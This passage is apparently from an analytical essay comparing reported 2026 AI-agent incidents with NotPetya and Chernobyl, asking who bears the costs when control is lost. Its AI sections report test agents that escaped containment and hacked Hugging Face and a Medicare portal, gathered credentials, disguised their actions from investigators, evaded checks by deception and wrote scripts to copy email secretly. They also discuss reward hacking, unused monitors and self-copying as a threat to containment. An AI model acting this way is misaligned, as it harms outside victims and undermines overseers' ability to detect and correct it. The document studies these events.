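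The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets with apparent links to the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face then had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, according to *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express. Although Hugging Face could replace passwords and servers, it could not take back the code that the agents had copied, or the private test data that some of them had posted publicly, as OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was also a victim, as its agents turned back towards its own network between 13 and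 19 July and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

On 19 July, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, six days after the break-in had ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced it. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found this out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had begun to contain the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were behind it.

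There had been earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to one of the cybersecurity tests, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the holes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way out. This was a small-scale example of a failure that looked contained but was the early stage of a larger one.

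### The breach of the Medicare portal

The second accident happened before the first but took much longer to come to light. It involved Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, which is run by the government agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the episode from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

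An internal OpenAI agent, also without the safeguards of a public model, was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it instead broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. It also read some of the portal's internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records or personal information, deleted anything or kept its access.

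OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity that followed the Hugging Face attack. The company told Australia on 10 September, almost 12 weeks after the breach, by emailing a public address for reporting security flaws. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

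On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and called the company's response "not good enough", as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon said the company had held back because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

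The harm was therefore slight, and almost all of it fell abroad. Services Australia could repair the portal but could not undo the copying of non-public statistics. The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review of its systems and began considering whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. It also gained another argument for the AI safety legislation it plans to introduce in 2027.

### What the failures cost, and who paid

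OpenAI's main loss from the July attack was time. It quarantined the research model and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to The New Indian Express. On 26 August the company's largest planned training run was still on hold, and OpenAI wrote of "significant cost and delays to frontier research". An OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work that month, a person familiar with the matter said in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*.

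By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 dedicated processors to search for further incidents. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* reports that Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation and issued a subpoena. California sued on 16 November, seeking an injunction and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. It alleges at least 80 cyber incidents, though no court has yet tested the allegations. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, less than OpenAI spends on its search in a day. A court could count violations in other ways, and an order to change how the company tests its models might cost it far more.

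The incidents may also have delayed a model release. Inc. Russia (2026) mentions reports that a model called GPT-6.2 Astra was running late, but OpenAI has not confirmed any connection to the incidents.

Both accidents count as deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues devised. The next category, bounded loss of control, starts at about $1.4 billion, and OpenAI's review, at $500,000 a day, would take more than seven years to cost that much. The cost of delaying OpenAI's research is harder to estimate and could be the largest, but the company chose the delay, and it was short. The Medicare breach fits the category of deviation easily, while the July attack fits less well because deviation is supposed to be easy to stop. OpenAI could end the attack by stopping its own tests once it knew what was happening, but it took 11 days to find out, and the scale has no separate measure for how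 long a failure goes unnoticed.

Experts disagree about whether even the July attack counts as loss of control. Stuart Russell, whose work helped establish the all-or-nothing picture, told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and gave the attack as his example, the Hindustan Times reported. *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026), by a law scholar in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that describing the agents as beyond their makers' control is misleading because the companies could have specified what their software was allowed to do. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. The attack meets the European definition of loss of control but not the International AI Safety Report's, since OpenAI always had a clear path to regaining control.

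For a race, the more useful question is who bore the loss. The Medicare breach did not itself harm OpenAI, and might never have if the company had kept quiet. The July attack did damage OpenAI's own systems, but the company's larger losses came after people learned of it, from its decision to pause and then from investigations and lawsuits. Publicity and law moved part of the loss back to the owner, much as Tan's proposed liability would.

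This depends on somebody finding out and on a court or parliament being able to act. A government running a secret project would not have to answer to California's attorney general, and it could refuse to send anyone to Sydney. Its agents' accidents abroad might do it little harm unless the victim traced them and retaliated. A spillover share above 1, where outsiders suffer more than the owner, is therefore more plausible for a secretive state than for an American company. As far as the public record shows, though, neither accident harmed a strategic rival of the United States, so the two cases show that harm can cross a border but not how it would divide between two competing powers.

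### Other cases in 2026

Other companies' agents were also involved in incidents. Anthropic disclosed four between July and September in which models being tested reached real systems because they had been connected to the internet by mistake. Google's Gemini agents broke into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity experiments. In November, the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* collected complaints about agents from Meta and xAI. Cornelißen's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026) described another OpenAI case, in which an agent prepared to copy emails in secret. The case involving Epoch AI, a research organisation, comes from a secondary account, AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026). Epoch could not confirm for itself which model the agents had used.

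| Owner | What happened | Who was on the receiving end | Recovery | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One test agent downloaded a real business's user data and deleted records; another uploaded a malicious package that real systems installed | Outside businesses and their users | A third agent backed off by itself after breaking into accounts; the copied data cannot be recalled | Hindustan Times |
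| Google (model), Trajectory Labs (operator) | About 40 agents, reportedly Gemini 4 Argon, sought confidential data on a live website in October | Epoch AI | Epoch noticed the activity; some agents came back after the operator moved the experiment to a copy of the site | AndreyEx |
| Meta | The assistant Muse read an employee's private Signal messages | Meta's own staff | Signal began blocking screenshots and called its remedy incomplete | Daily Caller News Foundation |
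| xAI | Two agents made 31 attempts in five days to open apps on staff accounts | NewCore, a security company | The attempts failed | Daily Caller News Foundation |
| OpenAI, 20 September | An agent in a training run allegedly left its test environment and reached an outside chatbot | No known victim | OpenAI detected it within minutes, but the run allegedly continued for two hours | IBTimes UK |
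| OpenAI, disclosed 18 November | An agent with a document to write about fitness produced scripts for secretly copying outgoing email | Nobody | Automatic monitoring caught it; the scripts never ran | Cornelißen |

These are the incidents that somebody noticed and made public. California says OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly reported only 27 by the time of the lawsuit. In October the company disclosed four more cases, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but had not discovered them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reports of lost control, counted 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, its highest figure so far. Some of that rise may reflect closer attention after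 the Hugging Face attack.

All of the cases look like deviation. In most of them, the people at risk were outside the company that built the model.

### Whether the agents were simply too weak

The incidents support the view that a loss of control can be partial and that the owner can survive it. Hundreds of agents acted together against their owner's instructions, broke into another company and took over part of their owner's network, but both companies continued to operate.

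Its defenders can reasonably reply that people contained these agents only because the agents were weak, and that a superintelligence would have been harder to stop. Several details of the July attack support this reply. Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack on Hugging Face. It wound down after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why so many had ended at once. The agents also made mistakes that a more capable system might avoid. They obstructed each other's work and used elaborate deception to get past a check that did not exist.

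Agents also successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined. The disguises were small in scale, and the investigators could still piece together what had happened. But such investigations depend on accurate records, and if a system were better at falsifying them, its owner might not know what it had done or whether it had stopped.

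However, the agents succeeded in large part because OpenAI had not switched on defences it already had. The company had tools for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It now says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software around its public products could make such attacks more than 100 times less likely. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the company had improved its monitors with hindsight. Even so, they suggest that the agents escaped partly because OpenAI was careless, which it can correct.

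OpenAI seems to have become quicker at noticing incidents. It took almost eight weeks to document the Medicare breach and 11 days to detect the July escape. In September it reportedly needed minutes, and in October automatic monitoring caught the email scripts before they ran. This comparison may overstate the improvement, because an autumn incident that OpenAI was slow to notice might still be undiscovered. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

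The research literature gives little help in deciding how far to extrapolate. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that might lead a system to seek power and resist correction, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which is a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. None of the studies scored highly on whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. The evidence covers only systems available by mid-2025, and Uuk and colleagues state that a weak verdict on those systems does not limit how dangerous more capable ones could be.

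The July attack fills one of the gaps in evidence they identify. They found two studies of reward hacking, in which a system earns a good score by unintended means, but considered it unconfirmed whether the behaviour would arise under natural conditions. OpenAI regards reward hacking as a main cause of the attack, and nobody had staged the attack to provoke that behaviour.

The evidence about power-seeking is weaker. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting access and credentials for the group, which resembles what theorists expect of a system when power would help it reach almost any goal. But other agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which is hard to reconcile with self-preservation.

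Self-copying may be the ability that matters most for containment. OpenAI could end the July episode by stopping the agents because they were its own test runs. It would lose that option if a system could set itself up on computers elsewhere. Uuk and colleagues found only two studies of this ability in their sample, and their results conflicted.

The defenders of the no-winner argument are right that the 2026 accidents cannot show whether anyone would survive the failure of a superintelligence. But their reply applies only to the end of the race. States will build weaker systems first, and some of those will fail in ways that their owners survive.

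### Whether the incidents slowed the race

Small failures would make a total failure less likely if they frightened developers into slowing down. OpenAI did slow down, but apparently not for long. California's complaint describes an escape from a training run on 20 September, and the agent that wrote the email scripts was in another training run on 17 October. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) describes how the company was also using an unreleased cybersecurity model that month to find flaws in the Linux operating system. These events show that OpenAI had not stopped building, though they don't show that it was back at full speed.

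Elsewhere in the industry, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for some way to slow development, and several company heads spoke of "pacing the frontier". War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* warns that such calls could become "performative restraint". Some evidence points to pressure in the other direction. The time the UK's AI Security Institute has to test models before release has reportedly shrunk from five weeks to five days. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April, wrote that with competition so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". His remark concerned the theft of technology more than runaway agents, but preventing either takes time from the same engineers.

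The incidents seem to have changed how OpenAI uses its resources, but a developer can make these changes and keep racing. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the share of computing power devoted to alignment had risen substantially, to a "low double-digit percentage". The company has also agreed to let four outside organisations study its internal systems, though it can still withhold some material.

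It is hard to identify a competitor that gained from OpenAI's pauses. The New Indian Express describes the fear that a pause "hands the advantage to a rival lab across town or across the border", but gives no example of a rival that took advantage of OpenAI's. A delay to GPT-6.2 Astra, if confirmed, would be the best candidate for a relative gain by a rival. Anthropic had a modest success at the Sydney hearing, where it could say it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites, but both it and Google had disclosed break-ins of their own. OpenAI similarly argues in its defence against California that every large developer faces these risks and that the lawsuit singles out one developer.

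That may be the main reason nobody obviously profited. A rival gains more from a failure it doesn't share, but companies that build similar agents and test them in similar ways are likely to have similar accidents at around the same time. The problem isn't confined to American companies. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, reported that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation. A two-week pause also leaves a rival little time to exploit a failure.

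## NotPetya: a state cyberweapon that spread beyond its target

OpenAI's agents did too little damage to show how the harm from a serious failure would be divided among countries. The 2017 malware NotPetya gives a better idea, although it was not AI and its makers released it on purpose. Several Western governments attribute it to the Russian military. It copied itself between computers, destroyed data and reached more than 60 countries during a conflict between two, and much of the damage fell on companies that had nothing to do with the conflict.

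### From Ukrainian tax software to the world

On 27 June 2017, attackers released NotPetya through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. About 80 percent of the country's businesses and state institutions used M.E.Doc, according to Euromaidan Press' *Money is not always the answer* (2017). *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) explains that foreign companies with Ukrainian offices used it too, because the government required it for tax reporting. The malware then spread automatically through each company's internal network, helped by a tool that hackers had leaked from the U.S. National Security Agency two months earlier. Many of those networks crossed borders, and by the end of the first day Fortune (2017) listed victims in Britain, the United States and Russia.

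Ukraine suffered first and most widely. *Companies, governments assess damage from latest malware* (Satter and Bajak, 2017) lists government offices, banks, cash machines, petrol stations and supermarkets among the victims. The radiation monitoring system at Chernobyl went offline, according to *NotPetya* (2017), a case summary by the NATO-linked cyber defence centre CCDCOE. A Ukrainian official estimated that one in ten government and company PCs were affected, but told the Associated Press that this was a "guesstimate" (Fox Business, *Ukraine official*).

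Infected computers displayed a demand for $300, but the attackers had no working system for collecting payments and releasing data. Ukraine's security service concluded within days that the ransom was a cover for sabotage, and it blamed Russia. In February 2018 the British and American governments also blamed Russia, as did Australia, Canada, Denmark and New Zealand (Segal, *Cyber Week in Review*, 2018). Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that the malware had infected Russian computers as well (Fortune, 2018). In 2020 an American grand jury charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, but no court has tried the charges. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that four of the officers had written parts of NotPetya (*Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*).

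### The damage by victim

Most accounts put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion, but no published breakdown covers the full amount. The White House statement of February 2018 gives only "billions of dollars", although writers often credit the $10 billion figure to the White House.

The best figures are for large publicly traded companies. Crosignani and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, collected them from company filings and thousands of news articles. The two national estimates at the bottom of the table come from Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher. He gave the estimate for Ukraine in *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* and the one for Russia in an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative.

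| Victim | Estimated loss | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (United States) | $670 million | Interrupted drug manufacturing, research and sales; missed vaccine orders |
| FedEx (United States) | $400 million | Delays at its European subsidiary TNT for more than six weeks |
| Maersk (Denmark) | $300 million | A 20 percent drop in shipping volume while staff worked by hand |
| Mondelez (United States) | $180 million | Disrupted food deliveries; $84 million went on restoring networks |
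| Reckitt Benckiser (Britain) | $117 million | Halted production and invoicing at several sites |
| Nuance (United States) | $92 million | Loss of its dictation service for hospitals |
| Beiersdorf (Germany) | $43 million | Days without email; sales delayed to the next quarter |
| WPP (Britain) | $15 million | Limited damage, because its systems were only partly connected |
| Ukraine as a whole | $200–560 million | Widespread disruption of government and business |
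| Russia as a whole | $245 million; $735 million at most | Some bank branches closed; little interruption at the largest firms |

The eight companies lost about $1.8 billion in total. Crosignani and colleagues conservatively estimate that the companies' customers lost a further $7.3 billion in profits because deliveries and services stopped. Together these losses come to about $9 billion, not counting Ukraine, Russia or companies without public accounts. The usual total of $10 billion is therefore plausible if it includes customers' losses, but looks too high for direct damage alone. Johansmeyer, who relies partly on insurance claims, gives much higher figures for Merck and FedEx but can still trace only $4.9 billion to particular victims.

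The damage figure for Ukraine has less support than its frequent repetition suggests. The upper end, half a percent of GDP, comes from a remark by the finance minister, who called it his "boldest assumption". Johansmeyer could find no method behind it. Johansmeyer's lower figure of $200 million is also a guess. It assumes that the damage exceeded 0.2 percent of GDP, which some insurance scholars treat as the minimum for an economically significant cyberattack.

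The estimate of Russian losses is even less certain. The known victims include the oil company Rosneft, the bank Sberbank, the consumer lender Home Credit and the medical company Invitro. None has published its losses. Johansmeyer put the losses of Maersk and Merck at 0.65 to 1 percent of annual revenue and applied those percentages to Rosneft and Sberbank. Both had kept their main operations running, so he took only a fifth of the result, a fraction he admits is arbitrary. That gave him $180 million, which he raised to $245 million to cover about 18 smaller victims. As a test, he tripled the total, but found the result hard to believe because it would leave too little of Russia's reported cyber losses that year to account for two other major attacks.

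### How unequal the harm was

If the $10 billion damage estimate is roughly right, Ukraine suffered between 2 and 6 percent of the damage and Russia between 2 and 7 percent. Around nine-tenths fell on countries outside the conflict, even though about three-quarters of the infected computers were in Ukraine. An infected computer at a global shipping line can hold up far more trade than one in a Ukrainian shop.

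Ukraine's and Russia's losses may not have been far apart in dollars. Ukraine lost a little over twice as much on Johansmeyer's main figures, but Russia lost more if we take his lowest figure for Ukraine and his highest for Russia. Relative to the size of its economy, Ukraine clearly did worse, losing half a percent of its GDP, about 30 times the share that Russia lost. Even with the least favourable combination of figures, Ukraine's share was about four times as large. The spillover share measured this way was well above 1, but NotPetya was an attack on Ukraine, so this doesn't show how the harm from an accident would have been divided between the two countries.

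Bystanders' losses were more like those from an accident and followed no strategic pattern. The four American companies in the table lost about $1.3 billion, five times the estimate for Russia, but the American economy was about 12 times larger. So Russia may have done proportionally more direct damage to itself than to the United States, its main rival. Denmark lost a larger share of its GDP than either because it is small and home to Maersk.

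### Accident or accepted risk

The makers of NotPetya probably did not intend to stop Danish ships or American vaccine production. CCDCOE says that the malware was meant to spread only through internal networks, perhaps to keep it focused on Ukraine, but that multinational companies' networks carried it abroad. Crosignani and colleagues also write that it spread "inadvertently" beyond its original target. Infections in Russia support this view, since a government has little reason to attack its own oil company and largest bank.

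The spread beyond Ukraine was foreseeable, even if the attackers did not want it. They chose a program that nearly every business in Ukraine used, including the branches of foreign firms, and built the malware to spread by itself. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* blames the malware's "indiscriminate design" and calls the release reckless. "Reckless" seems the most accurate word, although no public evidence shows what the officers expected or what their superiors had approved.

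In *The Subversive Trilemma*, the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that cyber operations force a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, so that more of one usually means less of the others. This trade-off might explain why attackers accept such a risk. NotPetya's makers could have kept more control by aiming at chosen Ukrainian ministries and checking each target, but they would have affected far fewer computers. A developer who lets an AI system act faster and more widely than people can supervise makes a similar trade.

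### Whether Russia came out ahead

Russia probably made a small economic gain relative to Ukraine alone, but any political gain is doubtful. Maschmeyer examined five major disruptive cyber operations in the conflict and concluded that such operations offer limited strategic value at best. An American prosecutor said the attackers had caused unprecedented damage for "small tactical advantages". Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 also suggests that years of hacking had not brought Ukraine back under its influence, though a state might use both hacking and military force without expecting hacking to succeed alone.

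The penalties were modest too. In June 2018 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned five Russian firms and three of their executives, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Romanian companies hit by costly GRU-conducted NotPetya cyberattack*. The sanctions also responded to other operations, so nobody can say how much of the penalty was for NotPetya. The criminal charges named officers living in Russia, beyond the reach of American courts. Johansmeyer considers the outside response negligible and Russia's own losses too small to change its calculations.

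The accused unit's later conduct supports him. Prosecutors allege that it attacked the Winter Olympics in South Korea less than eight months after NotPetya. They also allege that it defaced Georgian websites in 2019, after the accusations and sanctions. These attacks were narrower, which might reflect caution or different targets. Either way, losing control of a weapon that did costly damage abroad did not persuade its owner to give up the programme.

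Some companies may have gained more clearly than any state did. Crosignani and colleagues found that customers of firms hit by NotPetya became more likely to take on other suppliers in the same industry and to drop the affected firm. The technical damage lasted weeks, but the loss of business to competitors lasted longer. A country hoping to profit from a rival's accident would look for this pattern, although the study measured trading relationships, not military or technological leads.

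### Rebuilding

Maersk lost the use of computers, phones and gate systems at its terminals around the port of New York and New Jersey, so workers there went back to paper. In ten days, the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications, which was close to building a new network. During that time, staff handled about 80 percent of the usual volume by hand. Maersk lost $300 million, about 1 percent of that year's revenue.

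Others took longer to recover. The French building materials company Saint-Gobain needed two weeks to return to normal, according to the security firm Bitdefender. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost its main clinical systems for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month. Even a week is dangerous for a hospital, because delaying an operation can cause harm that restoring the servers doesn't undo. The affected companies' customers used cash reserves and bank loans to maintain investment and employment.

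The direct losses of eight companies are enough on their own to classify NotPetya as bounded loss of control by cost, but it was mild in duration. Jason Healey, a historian of cyber conflict, had noticed this combination in 2013. Lawfare quotes him as writing that the effects of cyber incidents had so far been "either widespread but fleeting, or persistent but narrowly focused".

### What carries over to a runaway AI

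Healey's rule held for NotPetya partly because the malware was simple. It ran the same instructions everywhere and had no goal that a company's recovery would block. Once technicians had wiped the machines and closed the routes between them, it did not look for another way in. An AI system might look for one, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A more capable system could also corrupt backups, and then ten days of reinstallation might achieve nothing. Maersk's recovery is therefore good evidence that a modern company can survive suddenly losing its network, but not that it could take the network back from an opponent.

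An AI with goals might also do less visible damage than NotPetya at first and be much harder to remove. NotPetya destroyed the computers it depended on to spread, whereas an AI that needed working computers, electricity and money would have reason to preserve them.

NotPetya could run on any ordinary office PC, whereas the most capable AI models need large numbers of specialised processors. Such a model could therefore copy itself less widely and would have fewer places where it could run undetected. It could still spread harm beyond those places by writing and releasing simple malware that runs on ordinary computers.

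Russia suffered relatively little damage partly because the attackers released NotPetya through Ukrainian software. A runaway AI would normally start in its owner's data centres, with its owner's passwords and connections. If infections again clustered around the point of release, the owner's country would be hit hardest, as Ukraine was.

How much a rival suffered would then depend on its ties to that country. Separate networks and software would protect it from direct infection, as WPP's loosely connected systems protected much of the company, but not from shortages. Crosignani and colleagues found that the customers' losses fell mainly on those with few alternative suppliers and did not spread to the customers' own customers. A state that bought little from an affected rival, or could easily buy elsewhere, might be almost unharmed, while one that relied on the rival for chips, medicines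 or cloud computing would suffer even if the AI never entered its networks.

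## Chernobyl: whether rivals gained from a disaster

The Chernobyl disaster began inside the country responsible for it, unlike NotPetya, which its makers released abroad. On 26 April 1986, operators at the nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine switched off some of a reactor's safety systems to run a test. As the cooling water turned to steam, the reactor's design made its power rise until the pressure blew the core apart. The Soviet Union suffered most of the damage, and it ceased to exist less than six years later. Chernobyl is therefore the obvious example for anyone who thinks a state can profit when a rival loses control of a dangerous technology.

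### Where the harm fell

The reactor released large amounts of radioactive material for ten days, and changing winds spread it over most of Europe. Instruments detected traces in Canada, Japan and the United States (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 1995), but dangerous amounts stayed much closer to the plant. The main UN assessment, the Chernobyl Forum's *Chernobyl's Legacy* (2005), reports that caesium-137, the substance that has caused farmers the most lasting trouble, contaminated more than 200,000 square kilometres of Europe. Over 70 percent of that land is in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine.

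The threshold for contaminated land is 37 kilobecquerels per square metre, about ten times the level that earlier global fallout had left in Europe. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, gives these figures for 1986:

| Country | Land above the threshold (km²) | Land above five times the threshold (km²) | Effects on farming and food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 57,900 | 8,100 | 17,300 hectares taken out of farming at first |
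| Belarus | 46,500 | 16,600 | 130,000 hectares taken out of farming at first |
| Ukraine | 41,900 | 4,700 | 57,000 hectares taken out of farming at first |
| Sweden | 12,000 | None | Cattle kept off contaminated pasture; limits on caesium in food |
| Austria | 8,600 | None | Advice against feeding cows fresh grass for a short time |
| Norway | 5,200 | None | Crops above a caesium limit ploughed back in |

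About a tenth of Austria was above the threshold, a larger share than in Ukraine. But all of the more heavily contaminated land was in the three Soviet republics, and so were the people who had to move. The authorities evacuated 116,000 people in 1986 and relocated another 220,000 in later years. Radiation sickness killed 28 emergency workers in 1986. The Chernobyl Forum projects up to 4,000 eventual cancer deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people, but warns that nobody can estimate the number reliably.

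In western Europe the accident was mainly a problem for farmers, in some places for decades. Britain restricted 9,800 farms with more than four million sheep because the animals grazed on contaminated uplands. *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls* (Wearne, 2012), a paper for the board of Britain's Food Standards Agency, reports that 335 farms were still under restriction in 2012. By then the controls cost public bodies about £650,000 a year.

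Belarus, Russia and Ukraine received 71 percent of the caesium that fell on Europe. If caesium were a fair measure of harm, the spillover share for the rest of the continent would be about 0.4. It would be far smaller for the Soviet Union's rivals, because Sweden, Finland and Austria were neutral. The IAEA lists only about 6,700 square kilometres of contaminated land in NATO countries, less than 4 percent of the total, although its list omits Germany and Britain. The share for the United States was close to zero.

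### The cost to the Soviet Union

Soviet estimates of the disaster's cost rose quickly. In September 1986 the finance minister put the direct cost at 2 billion roubles, or $2.9 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Put Cost of Chernobyl at $2.9 Billion* (1986). By January 1988 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had put the cost at nearly 8 billion roubles, including lost output, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported.

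The CIA's *USSR* (1986), a preliminary analysis, allowed for up to 25 billion roubles in costs but still expected the direct damage to the Soviet economy to be "relatively minor". The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, made available a higher estimate of at most 45 billion roubles in direct spending up to 2000. Even that would average 3 billion a year, less than 1 percent of a state budget of more than 400 billion.

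The costs arrived more suddenly than these averages suggest. The historian Zubok writes in *Gorbachev and the Chernobyl Disaster* that the first month alone cost 3 billion roubles. Nikolai Ryzhkov, then prime minister, remembered it as a "devastating blow to our convalescent economy". The country also lost electricity at the start of a new five-year plan and needed some 350,000 people for emergency and clean-up work in 1986 and 1987.

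Much of Chernobyl's cost came after the Soviet Union collapsed. Belarus spent 22 percent of its national budget on Chernobyl in 1991, and Ukraine was still spending 5 to 7 percent when the Chernobyl Forum reported. Belarus has estimated its losses over 30 years at $235 billion. Most of this must be lost production, since the government spent just over $19 billion on its relief programmes between 1990 and 2025, according to Pozirk's *Management Academy assesses damage from Chernobyl accident at $235 billion*. By cost, Chernobyl would easily qualify as a bounded loss of control in Stix and colleagues' terms. But the direct expense was too small to explain the Soviet collapse, so any large gain for rivals must have come from the disaster's political effects.

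### The silence of the first days

Soviet leaders learned of the explosion early on 26 April, and officials reached the plant within hours. The next day they evacuated Pripyat, the nearest city, which had nearly 50,000 inhabitants. They told the public nothing until 28 April, and the rest of the world first heard of the disaster from Swedish scientists. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not speak about it publicly until 14 May.

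The CIA's *The Chernobyl' Accident* (1987), a once secret study of the political effects, describes an information blackout that ended only under international pressure. Gorbachev later denied a cover-up, saying that the leadership "simply had no information for a day and a half" (Gorbachev Foundation, 2006). The CIA's chronology makes this hard to accept. The general in charge of the army's chemical troops alerted his units less than two hours after the explosion, and by that evening they were measuring radiation around the plant.

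The silence also physically harmed people. Children received much of their radiation dose by drinking milk from cows that had eaten contaminated grass. Officials advised the managers of collective farms about milk, but not the many rural families who kept their own cows. By 2002, doctors in the three countries had diagnosed more than 4,000 thyroid cancers in people who had been children or adolescents in 1986. The Forum thinks radiation probably caused a large share of these cases. Most of the patients survived.

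### The case that rivals gained

Gorbachev wrote in *Turning Point at Chernobyl* (2006) that the accident, more than his own reforms, was "perhaps the main cause" of the Soviet collapse. (The Japan Times' *Turning point at Chernobyl* (2006), an early printing of the same article, has "real cause".) He put more weight on speech than on money, arguing that the disaster had opened the way to so much free expression that the Soviet system could no longer continue.

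There is evidence for each step of this argument. In 1987 the CIA found that the delay in reporting the accident had eroded confidence in the government, especially in Ukraine, Belarus and the Baltic republics. Baltic residents saw the call-up of reservists for the clean-up as ethnic discrimination, and some protested. About 60 members of Ukraine's Academy of Sciences signed a petition against building two more reactors at Chernobyl, and Moscow shelved the plan.

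Environmental protest then became a fairly safe way to oppose the government. Pollution was an important issue in the Soviet elections of 1989 and the republics' elections a year later, according to The New York Review of Books. In April 1990, after officials admitted that the damage was worse than they had said, tens of thousands of people marched in Ukraine to demand trials (Los Angeles Times, *Chernobyl Toll Was 300, Soviet Lawmaker Says*, 1990). In *Was Chernobyl the Catalyst for the Soviet Union's Collapse?* (2025), Gillham argues that the accident helped dismantle censorship and gave independence movements a common cause.

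Gorbachev had reason to emphasize Chernobyl's role in the Soviet collapse, however, because his own reforms also preceded the collapse. Historians who give more weight to other causes point to a long economic decline, the fall in oil prices in 1986, national movements with much older grievances, and the reforms themselves, which weakened the party's control before anything was ready to replace it.

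Zubok calls Chernobyl "a major factor" but attributes much of its effect to how Gorbachev reacted. In Zubok's account, Gorbachev blamed the ageing heads of the nuclear industry, one of the few Soviet industries with world-class achievements, and concluded from the crisis that the whole system needed another revolution. The CIA similarly noted that he used the accident to push for openness and to remove officials left over from the Brezhnev era, and it thought he had lost political momentum only temporarily. A more cautious leader might have tightened censorship instead. The Soviet government had kept an earlier nuclear disaster, the 1957 explosion at the Mayak plutonium plant, secret for three decades without any comparable effect on its authority.

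The geography of the collapse doesn't fit a simple version of Gorbachev's claim either. Belarus had the most heavily contaminated land, but in March 1991 about 83 percent of its voters chose to preserve the Soviet Union. Lithuania, which received little fallout, had declared independence a year earlier. Fear of other reactors may explain part of the difference, because Lithuania had a Chernobyl-type plant at Ignalina that people had demonstrated against in 1986 and 1987. But Lithuania had lost its independence only in 1940, and many Lithuanians wanted it back for reasons unrelated to reactors. The accident probably hastened the collapse by giving protesters a cause and reformers an argument, but the evidence is too weak to show that the Soviet Union would have survived without it.

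### The case that rivals did not gain

The accident harmed other countries in ways that had little to do with how much fallout they received. The IAEA lists just 300 square kilometres of contaminated land in Italy, but in November 1987 Italians voted by large majorities to repeal laws that supported nuclear power, and the country's last reactors closed for good in 1990. Italy gave up an energy source because of an accident in a foreign reactor of a different design. Soviet citizens had less influence over nuclear power, and the CIA remarked that, unlike people in the West, they had not campaigned successfully against it.

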